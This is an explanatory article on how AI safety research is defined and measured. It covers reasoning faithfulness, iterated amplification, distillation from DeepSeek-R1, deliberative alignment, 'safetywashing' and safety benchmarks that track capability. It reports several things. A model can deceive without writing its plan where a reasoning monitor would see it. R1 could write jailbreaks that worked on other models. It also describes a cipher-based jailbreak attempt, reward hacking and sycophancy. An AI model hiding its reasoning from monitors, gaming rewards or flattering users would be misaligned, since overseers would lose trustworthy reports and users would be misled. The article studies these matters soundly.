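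These studies compare one piece of text with another, which is only indirect evidence about the model's computation. When an answer contradicts the reasoning before it, the stated conclusion did not determine the answer, but agreement between the two doesn't show that it did. Researchers could test this more directly by changing something that might influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, they could add a hint that points to option C. If the model switches to C but never mentions the hint, its reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

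Faithfulness matters for oversight because developers want to use written reasoning as a warning system. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) mentions monitoring models' reasoning for signs of deception as one of the company's areas of safety research. Such a monitor could catch a model that writes down a plan to deceive, but it would miss one that deceives without writing the plan down, even if the rest of its reasoning looked sound.

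### Iterated amplification

Distillation acquired an alignment meaning through a proposal for supervising work that no person could do or judge alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Training a model to imitate human judgements would limit it to human ability, and waiting to see which design worked better could take ten years. Training it towards an easier measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, might teach it to manipulate them. They propose a method called iterated amplification instead:

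1. A person divides a question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which neighbourhoods it would serve.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers. The person and the copies together form an amplified system that should do better than one copy.
4. The model learns to give the amplified system's answer directly. This is the distillation step.
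5. The improved model becomes the assistant in the next round.

One experiment shows how ability accumulates. A fixed shuffle moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to predict where an item will be after the shuffle is repeated many times. The only guidance is a rule for dividing the problem, so that 32 shuffles become 16 followed by another 16. Once the model has learned to predict the result of two shuffles in one step, it can help produce training answers for four, then eight, and so on.

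The model learned five such tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. A simple program divided up the tasks in place of a person. It had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 examples per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues write that these experiments do not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) nevertheless introduced the method as "an AI safety technique", while stating that the company had tested it only on toy problems.

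The safety argument works by induction. The person has the right aims, so a model that imitates the person closely should act on them too, and so should a team of that person and copies of the model. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, requires distillation to produce a faster model that behaves as its overseer would have, without gaining new aims or losing old ones. It also requires amplification to preserve alignment when many copies work together. If either step fails in one round, the faulty model helps train its successor. If each round has a 5% chance of an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one over ten rounds is about 40%.

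The toy experiments could not test these conditions, because a model's prediction of a shuffle is either right or wrong. Distillation also may not preserve everything a person approved of. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve the task in a completely different way from how the person divided it. They see this as an advantage, since working through every small question separately would be slow. But it means a person can approve each part of the teacher's work without knowing how the student reaches the same answer.

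How the student learns also matters. In a comment on the summary, one reader thought the scheme was safe if each new model imitates the amplified system, but unsafe if the system only rewards the new model, which could then search for ways to earn the reward. The published experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use a learned reward.

### Copying reasoning for accuracy

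DeepSeek used distillation to give small models some of R1's ability. The company collected 800,000 examples generated with R1 and trained open models from the Qwen and Llama families to imitate them, without further reinforcement learning. It also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, for comparison:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
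|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Copied R1 | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Copied R1 | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Copied R1 | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | No copying from R1 | 9.3% | 32.9% |

Training the 32-billion-parameter model to copy R1 worked much better than training it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Even the smallest model trained to copy R1 beat GPT-4o in the mathematics competition, though not in programming. These results support DeepSeek's claim about performance, which is that the models are a cheaper way to give people access to strong reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't present this kind of distillation as a way to preserve alignment.

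*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to copy a group's reasoning. Several models debated a problem, each listing possible errors in its own answer, criticising two others and then revising. A single model then trained on the debates, rewarded mostly for matching the group's final answer, and rejoined the group. This follows the same outline as iterated amplification, in which a group outperforms one model and the model learns to match the group, except that no person directs the group or decides how to combine its answers.

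After one round, six models gained an average of 8.9 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of a grade-school mathematics test. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 42.0% to 55.9%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 55.6% to 66.2%, above the 60.8% that three models had reached by debating. One model got slightly worse on the easier version of the test, and a second round lowered the accuracy of the smallest models.

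Srivastava and colleagues tested models on five reasoning benchmarks, none of which measures safety. The models often abandoned a right answer to copy a confident wrong one, and tended to prefer longer arguments even when the logic was weak. New debate instructions reduced the copying. As with majority rewards, the training can still reinforce a shared error.

### When better reasoning made models less safe

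R1 and an ordinary chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, started from the same base model. DeepSeek's tests allow a comparison of their ability and safety without the external filter that the company uses in its own service:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems solved | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Average score on six public safety benchmarks | 91.5 | 85.9 |
| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |
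| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. With DeepSeek's filter, the last two figures fell to 2.3% and 4.3%, but people who download the models can run them without the filter.

The two models also had different safety training, so the table does not prove that training for reasoning damages safety. DeepSeek built a safety reward model for R1 from 106,000 labelled answers, but used this kind of learned reward only for the last 400 steps of training because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also finds some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and describes R1's weaknesses as unsurprising given its limited safety training. But it reports that R1 could use its reasoning to write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models as well as on R1 itself. Better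 safety training might stop R1 from complying with such requests, but the ability to write the jailbreaks came with the improvement in reasoning.

Distillation can pass on R1's reasoning while weakening the student's earlier safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* finds that a model distilled from R1 is less safe than its original version in every safety test. It also finds that unsafe answers from R1 models do more harm than those from models without such reasoning, because they give more useful help. Counting unsafe answers would not measure this added harm.

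The damage is at least partly reversible. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tests six models before distillation, after it, and again after further safety training. It also tests R1 before and after the same safety training. All seven models became safer after this training, with improvements ranging from 5.34% for the smallest distilled model to 20.29% for R1. Developers who distil reasoning for accuracy therefore have to retest safety and probably repeat some of the safety training, even if the student model was safe before distillation.

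### Copying reasoning about safety rules

OpenAI used distillation for a different purpose in its o-series reasoning models. In deliberative alignment, a model learns the company's written safety rules and how to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI describes four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that can see the rules filters the results.
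3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to imitate what remains. It has to recall the rules, because it can no longer read them.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that can see the rules, to make its reasoning more effective.

In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a way to take payments that the police could not trace, and tells the model not to reveal the decoded message. The model decodes the request, recognises the trick, considers the rule on illegal activity and refuses. OpenAI contrasts this with RLHF and constitutional AI, which use such rules only to produce training labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples.

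The teacher in step 2 is the same model as the student but has more information, which the student learns to do without. This resembles one round of iterated amplification and similarly requires that the teacher apply the rules correctly or that the filter catch its mistakes. OpenAI generated these examples without human-labelled answers, so whether this condition holds depends largely on the models.

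OpenAI reports that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. The second test matters because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. An OpenAI announcement, apparently reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), gives scores of 22 out of 100 for previous models and 84 for o1 on one of the company's hardest jailbreak tests.

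These results support the safety claim for o1 as a whole, but don't isolate the effect of copying the reasoning, because o1 was also a more capable model. DeepSeek's jailbreak tests also support that claim, with o1 giving unsafe answers 12.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for R1 without a filter. But the o1 figure may include the effect of OpenAI's external filters, and o1 rejected 79.8% of the requests outright.

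Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method with seven teacher models and six separate student models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Students also kept some of their old behaviour. They could write safety reasoning in the teacher's style and still end with an unsafe answer. When they failed on a first attempt, many of their other answers to the same prompt were safe.

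To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student's internal state with that of the same model before training. The states were more similar when the student gave an unsafe answer. This suggests that the student had learned to write the new reasoning but sometimes kept the old tendencies that determined its answer. Choosing whichever of eight answers had the internal state least similar to the original model's cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28–35% on three benchmarks. It also imposed an alignment tax, lowering scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

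### The content copied and the property tested

The same training step, in which a model learns to imitate text that a model wrote, can teach mathematics or safety rules. The models trained on R1's outputs mostly copied solutions to problems, and DeepSeek tested how many problems they could solve. OpenAI's model copied reasoning about when to help and when to refuse, and OpenAI tested whether it helped and refused correctly. Readers can't tell from the word "distillation" alone which of these a study has done.

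A student model can learn unsafe behaviour even from responses that look safe. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, students trained only on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones. The researchers found a likely cause in the reasoning that preceded the safe responses. Some of it did not identify the request as harmful, some went back and forth on whether to comply, and some included dangerous details, such as the components of a poison. A filter that checked only the final answer would have passed these examples, but the students learned from the reasoning too.

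The choice of which property to test matters as much. *On Deliberative Alignment* accepts that OpenAI's method works well against jailbreaks, but notes that the tests cover only whether a model follows a stated content policy, not whether it would deceive its developers or pursue a goal in ways they would not want. On this view, teaching a model to reason about rules helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes, but might make a badly intentioned one more effective. The essay is right that this limits what OpenAI's results can support, but following a content policy is still a safety property, and solving more mathematics problems does not measure it.

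Safety tests alone can miss a large loss of general ability. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained student models to copy safety reasoning from small teacher models, some became safer than students of larger teachers but lost more of their general ability. The largest student lost 48–57% of its general performance after copying from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers found this loss only because they also tested the students on mathematics and general knowledge.

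## How research acquires the safety label

Papers can describe the same training method as safety research or as capability research, so the method alone can't determine the label. A 2024 study of safety benchmarks by Ren, Basart and colleagues suggests three ways capability work comes to be called safety work: the authors' reputation, companies' public relations, and grant applications. Published papers point to two more: researchers can pass the label on when they cite an alignment proposal, and people who survey or count safety research can classify a paper as safety work.

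The evidence for these routes is uneven. Ren, Basart and colleagues describe each of theirs in a short paragraph and name no paper, company or grant, while citations and surveys leave public records. Still, the evidence for all five routes consists of reasoning and examples, which show that a route is possible but not how much research takes it.

### Reputation, publicity and grants

According to Ren, Basart and colleagues, people tend to treat whatever a safety team or a well-known safety researcher publishes as "safety-relevant by default", even if the same work would count as an ordinary capability paper with a different framing and other authors. The closest historical example is RLHF, which Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) describe in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* as "initially developed as a safety technique". That description is based on who developed RLHF and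 why, not on a test of what it does. But its developers had also argued for its safety value, so readers may have been persuaded by the argument rather than the names. An experiment could separate these two influences by hiding the authors' names from some readers and comparing how they classify the papers with how other readers do.

A whole organisation can similarly claim the label. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) consider research teams who believe that their motives are the purest and that they must therefore build powerful AI before their competitors do. By this reasoning, almost anything that keeps the team ahead counts as safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could keep such a lead, and argue that spending the money on safety research might reduce the risk more.

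Companies also have a reason to report safety metrics that rise with capability, because these make ordinary progress look responsible. Ren, Basart and colleagues expect this most when the public or regulators are paying attention. Anthropic's 2023 description of its honesty evaluations as tests of accuracy fits the pattern, but it could also be loose wording, and the description doesn't show why Anthropic chose it. The company that Scholl criticised in 2022 for calling its plan the "safest path to general intelligence" is a clearer case of publicity, but Scholl had read only the company's website and allowed that its plans might have merits the website did not explain.

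Delaney and colleagues describe what companies stand to gain. A reputation for safety helps them attract staff and customers, and RLHF makes a chatbot both more helpful and less likely to offend people. Companies might also design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. These incentives are not evidence of what any company has done, and others work in the opposite direction. A company may not publish a method that makes models both safer and more capable, because competitors could use it.

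Grant applications are the least documented route. Researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders, but there is little evidence of this in published papers. Hendrycks, for example, acknowledges a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, in a paper proposing stricter standards for safety claims. Such acknowledgements identify who funded the work without recording what the applicant promised. Documenting a case would require comparing an application with the resulting paper and with how the team described the work to other audiences.

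### Descent from an alignment proposal

Citations provide firmer evidence. In the clearest example, the 2025 paper on recommendations included the aim of judged debate, the "accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents", in its background on multi-agent debate.

Surveys can group methods in the same way. Delaney and colleagues have a category called "Enhancing human feedback", which begins with RLHF and continues with AI feedback, debate and iterated amplification. They connect these methods on the grounds that people will struggle to judge the work of more capable systems, and the later methods are meant to help them do so. They also warn that the category runs from techniques companies already use to speculative ones, and they expect companies to concentrate on the techniques already in use because those bring benefits sooner. A reader who sees only the category's total could miss this and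 assume that work on today's chatbots has the same purpose as the speculative proposals.

The terms can then become a test of what counts as safety research. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 keywords from surveys of the field to find safety papers. Their list includes "scalable oversight", "human feedback", "process supervision" and "outcome supervision". Outcome supervision, which DeepSeek used to train R1 in mathematics, is probably on the list because alignment researchers had compared it with process supervision. Roytburg and Miller did not rely on keywords alone, but searching for a term from an alignment paper can bring in work with no safety aim.

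### What the counts include

Several groups have counted safety papers, each using different criteria for what to include. Delaney and colleagues looked for research on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents. They went through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, searched a preprint server, and judged most papers by their titles and abstracts. They found 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024.

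Of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted as safety research, 31 (39%) were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpreting models' internal workings, ten about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Only one was about deliberately creating misaligned models to study, and none was mainly about controlling models that might be working against their developers. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research". They judged whether each paper was relevant to safety without asking whether it improved safety more than capability.

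The size of the human-feedback category matters because the count was meant to help funders find work that companies would neglect. If much of the category mainly improves products, the total makes companies' safety work look larger than it is. A funder might also conclude that debate needs no outside support because RLHF is well funded.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition. It included research that identifies or reduces harms from AI, or makes models more reliable or safer, and used a language model to help classify the papers. Between January 2020 and March 2025, five companies published 2,157 papers on generative AI, of which 383 (18%) met the definition. For six American universities, the figure was 795 of 6,104 (13%). The alignment category covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback,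 so the methods in dispute count as safety research by definition. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies are steering research towards alignment and evaluation methods "that improve performance".

Company publications help research acquire the safety label. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in 2022 under the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, using "aligning" for a gain that others would call usefulness. The title is accurate if alignment means doing what users ask. Someone sorting papers by title would probably file it under alignment without having to decide whether that definition is right.

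Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers instead of company papers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference series and narrowed them to 11,831 using their lists of safety and AI ethics keywords. In a test, the safety keywords found 91% of known safety papers but also matched 41% of unrelated ones. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and keep only papers mainly about safety or ethics. Its instructions defined safety research as work to ensure that advanced systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", which covers a good deal of ordinary engineering.

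*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defined safety research much more narrowly. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conference series, counting as safety only work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, misalignment and loss of control. It put general improvements in reliability in a separate class, partly in response to the 2024 study of safety benchmarks. By this definition, safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

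| Count | Papers examined | Counted as safety | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three AI companies, 2022–24 | 80 | Relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2,157 generative AI papers from five companies, 2020–25 | 383 | Reduces harm, or makes models safer or more reliable |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 conference papers, 2020–25 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics | Robust, reliable and behaves as intended |
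| Silva | 69,290 conference papers, 2020–25 | 2,182 | Misuse, misalignment or loss of control in highly capable systems |

Safety research makes up about 3% of papers in both conference counts, but the two counts largely cover different papers. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety with the initial classifications in Silva's own study. Only 27% were safety papers under Silva's narrower definition. Another 31% concerned reliability or explanation, 32% were general machine learning and 10% were ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from limited data.

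Even the narrower definition does not separate safety from capability gains. Silva counts 398 papers on alignment training and 113 on scalable oversight, but the language model was given only their titles and abstracts and did not assess their results. A paper could therefore qualify by presenting a mathematics experiment as a step towards overseeing stronger systems. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks, which are closer to what usually worries the public about advanced AI.

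All of these figures count papers, so they can show which topics appear under the safety label, but not how much of its budget or staff a company devotes to making AI safer. They also leave out unpublished work, which may include some of the most commercially valuable safety research.

### Telling deception from belief and loose categories

A misleading safety label may come from deliberate misrepresentation, a sincere belief, or a loose category. The paper can look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the paper.

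Proving deliberate misrepresentation would require evidence of what the researchers knew. Such evidence might show that they admitted in private that the work had no safety value, left out a safety test because the result was bad, or promised a safety benefit to a charitable funder while telling investors only about performance. None of the examples above comes with evidence of this kind.

People who sincerely believe in their work often leave a record of their reasons and change their minds when those reasons fail. In defending RLHF, Christiano estimated the harm it had done and admitted that much of the research meant to build on it had not worked with early models. Sincere people can also mislead themselves. A commenter on Scholl's 2022 post had given up a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, then realised that their real aim had been to do something that looked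 like a contribution to AI safety. The commenter had only a tenuous idea of how the work would lead to safer AI, and thought many colleagues were making a similar mistake.

Incentives can also distort research without anyone intending it. Some critics use "safetywashing" for AI company research whose errors consistently favour the company's finances or reputation, even if the researchers do not notice. They concede that this is hard to judge, because people are good at rationalising. But honest mistakes should sometimes make a company's methods look worse than they are, while biased ones should mostly make them look better, so a reviewer could collect a team's past safety claims, along with unpublished tests, and check which way the errors went. Some of these critics would hold researchers responsible regardless of intent, and compare their work to safety research that gives a tobacco company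 respectability.

Loose categories are easier to detect because people can label the same paper differently while its claims stay the same. The 1,882 reclassified papers are good evidence of this. So is multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues presented as a way to improve language models' capabilities before others connected it with oversight. A critic should therefore check whether researchers used the safety label themselves before accusing them of safetywashing.

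### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers justify the label in writing. Their X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe that permanently limits humanity's potential. It has 15 questions. Eight ask how the work might make advanced AI safer, six ask how it affects the balance between safety and capability, and the last invites clarifications. The six questions on balance ask the researchers to:

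- explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities;
- describe a way in which it could speed up capabilities or bring extreme risks closer;
- say whether it advances tasks that capability researchers already study;
- say whether it improves general abilities such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness or "executing clear instructions";
- say whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the task;
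- say whether its safety benefit comes along with, or as a result of, advances in capability.

The last four items are checkboxes. OpenAI's use of RLHF for InstructGPT would tick the box for helpfulness and following instructions. Process supervision in mathematics would tick the boxes for reasoning and for tasks that capability researchers already study. Neither would fail automatically, because under the sheet's rules no single answer is decisive. But the researchers would have to explain why their method improved safety more than capability, and most experiments on these methods did not test whether it did.

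Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in five sheets as examples. One covers a well-known 2017 paper on adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to resist small changes designed to fool it. The method makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images and takes more computation to train. These drawbacks help it on the questions about balance, since it does not advance general capability, but hurt it on an earlier question about competitive pressure, because companies will avoid a safety measure that makes their products worse. Companies will readily adopt a method with a negative alignment tax, but it is harder to show that such a method improves safety more than capability. The sheet therefore favours methods that improve safety and leave capability roughly unchanged.

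Another commenter on Scholl's 2022 post objected that most AI papers could be made to pass, because with enough abstraction researchers can find some situation in which their work would reduce extreme risks, whether or not it really does. The sheet's wording allows this because indirect benefits count, including better documentation, cheaper safety features and an improved "safety culture", and nearly all papers could claim at least one. Hendrycks and Mazeika include indirect benefits because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single cause, and a rule that recognised only direct effects would exclude useful work.

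The commenter cited the example of a paper on using machine learning to forecast world events. The safety argument in its sheet was that better forecasts could help political leaders through the turbulence that AI might cause. The commenter had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI progress, and had given up because the work did not seem to matter for alignment. The commenter also compared the sheet to the forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and feared that it would increase safetywashing by pressing researchers to write about safety even when they had nothing to say about it.

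A researcher who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the questionnaire, but thought they could exploit conversations and blog posts more easily. A completed questionnaire gives every audience the same explanation, and critics can challenge specific answers. Without one, the forecasting team could have told funders that its work helped with safety and left nothing in print to dispute. The researcher wanted to require the questionnaire only for papers that claimed to be about AI safety or sought safety funding, and reviewers would have to check the evidence behind the answers.

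That last condition matters most, and the two sides agree on it more than it first appears. If nobody checks the sheet, it is just a form to fill in, as the commenter feared, but if reviewers do check it, researchers have to commit to a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend measuring a method's effects on both safety and capability, which would give reviewers firmer evidence than the researchers' own explanation.

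Navaie (2026) later proposed a similar remedy, in which researchers would keep a record of the evidence behind a safety claim so that independent reviewers, funders and affected communities could inspect and contest it. Navaie compares this to clinical trials, which cannot cover every patient but still make claims about a treatment easier to check. The record would let outsiders see which safety property the researchers tested and what they left out. It would not prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe, because no finite set of tests can cover everything the system might encounter.

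### When the accusation is misused

A charge of safetywashing can also be unfair. One commenter objected in 2023 that safety, unlike carbon emissions, has no agreed measure, and worried that people would use the word "safetywashing" as a "bludgeon" against anyone who preferred a different approach. Their example was a researcher who thinks AI could kill many people through faulty weapons or medical diagnoses but finds the arguments about human extinction weak. This researcher works on the nearer dangers and honestly calls the work AI safety, but someone who reserves that term for existential risk might call the work safetywashing.

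The post's author accepted the concern, but replied that people also disagree about the right approach to climate change and humane farming. The reply is partly right, since a company can cut its emissions and still harm the environment in other ways. But people debating climate change at least have emissions as a common measurement, while people in AI safety often disagree about which harm to measure.

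Silva's study argues that the prevailing definition of safety, with its focus on catastrophic risks, excludes harms that Black communities already suffer. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxic-language filters work badly for speakers of African American English appeared as ethics research, although the filters are safety measures. On this view, useful safety work does not get the label, and a definition strict enough to keep out capability research could make that problem worse.

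Critics can reduce the risk of misuse by disputing a particular claim instead of a researcher's motives or right to call the work "safety". For example, they can say that a paper on process supervision measured correct answers but not whether people could follow the reasoning. The researchers can answer that criticism with evidence, whereas an accusation that the work is "not really safety" leaves them arguing about definitions.

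By late 2026 the dispute had moved from papers to companies. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and most of the other researchers behind the 2024 benchmark study worked, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different position that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

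## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

In a 2024 study, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether models that are better at ordinary tasks also score better on safety benchmarks. If so, a company can raise its safety scores just by training a larger model. They found high correlations for around half of the benchmarks they examined, including those for following human preferences and for scalable oversight.

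### How the study measured capability

The researchers tested 26 open chat models, with 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

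Next, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 columns that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first principal component, is the capability score:

capability score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

Here x is a model's rescaled result on each benchmark and w is the benchmark's weight. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The score ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. One of the researchers, who posts as adamk, suspects that a plain average of the benchmarks would have led to very similar conclusions.

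The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation, across models, between this score and a safety benchmark. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

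For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train the models, which they could estimate for 21 of them, and usually found a similar pattern.

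### Which scores rise and which fall

The researchers reversed some of the scores so that a higher one always means a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models look safer on the test, and a negative one means that they look less safe:

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Capabilities correlation (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More right answers about long passages | 88.8% |
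| ETHICS | Better judgement of everyday moral questions | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Better conversation, as rated by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | More right answers to graduate science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | More wins in votes by users | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More failed attacks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
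| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Less knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The sycophancy figure means that more capable chat models were more sycophantic. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer of them correctly. More capable models answered more questions correctly, so their safety scores were lower.

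WMDP is therefore a knowledge test on which a lower score counts as safer, and it tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does. But a larger model would usually do better on QuALITY and worse on WMDP, so a company could not use its WMDP score to present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

Robustness benchmarks with similar rationales had opposite correlations with general capability. ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while resistance to GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, had a correlation of −28.4%. Results in image recognition were similarly split, with 97.9% for naturally difficult photographs and −41.8% for images altered to cause errors. The high correlations count against one argument for studying robustness, which is that it concerns a model's worst cases and so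 should be separate from average ability.

"Safetywashing" concludes that researchers should measure how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general capability instead of arguing about it, and the evidence supports this conclusion. The paper also makes a much larger claim, calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research. Its results show that informal arguments are a poor way to predict benchmark correlations, but it does not test predictions based on those arguments about systems more capable than today's.

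### GPQA and QuALITY as oversight datasets

GPQA contains questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. This difficulty is meant to allow realistic experiments on how experts could get truthful information from AI systems that know more than they do. QuALITY contains questions that require a full understanding of a long passage, and it has also been used in oversight experiments.

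Ren, Basart and colleagues conclude that both are capability benchmarks and that many oversight methods developed with them are "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". The first conclusion follows from the correlations, since answering more GPQA questions unaided takes more scientific knowledge or better scientific reasoning. The claim about oversight methods needs other evidence, because no supervisor took part in these tests.

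Oversight experiments use GPQA's questions to test whether a judge who could not answer a question alone can choose the correct answer with help. The questions suit this purpose because they are difficult and have known answers, and their difficulty also makes GPQA a good test of capability. The criticism applies when researchers report only that a model's answers became more accurate. Ren, Basart and colleagues cite two papers on mathematics to show that "scalable oversight" had come to mean this kind of work, which is weak evidence about a whole field.

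### How one metric can hide another

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, looks like a safety property or a capability depending on how researchers measure it. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In its simplest form, for answers given with the same confidence c, of which a proportion p are right, it splits into two terms:

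Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% and does not depend on the stated confidence.

Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is 95% confident in every answer but right only 90% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, less than half of the first model's, entirely because it is more accurate.

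The researchers found this effect in real models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rankings by Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with rankings by accuracy, while rankings by calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. For image recognition, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The contrast was weaker for chat models on two other datasets, where calibration error had correlations of 38.6% and 47.9% with accuracy. The second figure is above the researchers' threshold for a low correlation.

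The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. If a technique changes the model's stated confidence but not its answers, refinement stays about the same and any improvement comes from calibration. The score is misleading for comparing models with different accuracy.

### What 26 models can establish

A correlation across 26 models is imprecise. For Chatbot Arena's 62.1%, a standard approximation converts the correlation to

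z = ½ ln(1.621 / 0.379) = 0.727

with a standard error of about 1/√(26 − 3), or 0.209. A 95% interval for z runs from 0.318 to 1.135, which converts back to correlations of 31% and 81%. The data are therefore compatible with a low correlation by the study's own standard, or with one as high as that between the SAT and ACT. The true interval is wider, because the researchers left out models that Chatbot Arena did not list. With 20 models, for example, it would run from about 25% to 83%.

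The same calculation gives 76% to 95% for QuALITY and −63% to 8% for human-written jailbreaks. This is good evidence that QuALITY scores rise with capability, but it leaves open whether resistance to jailbreaks falls. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the models are independent. Eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, and all 26 come from only eight developers.

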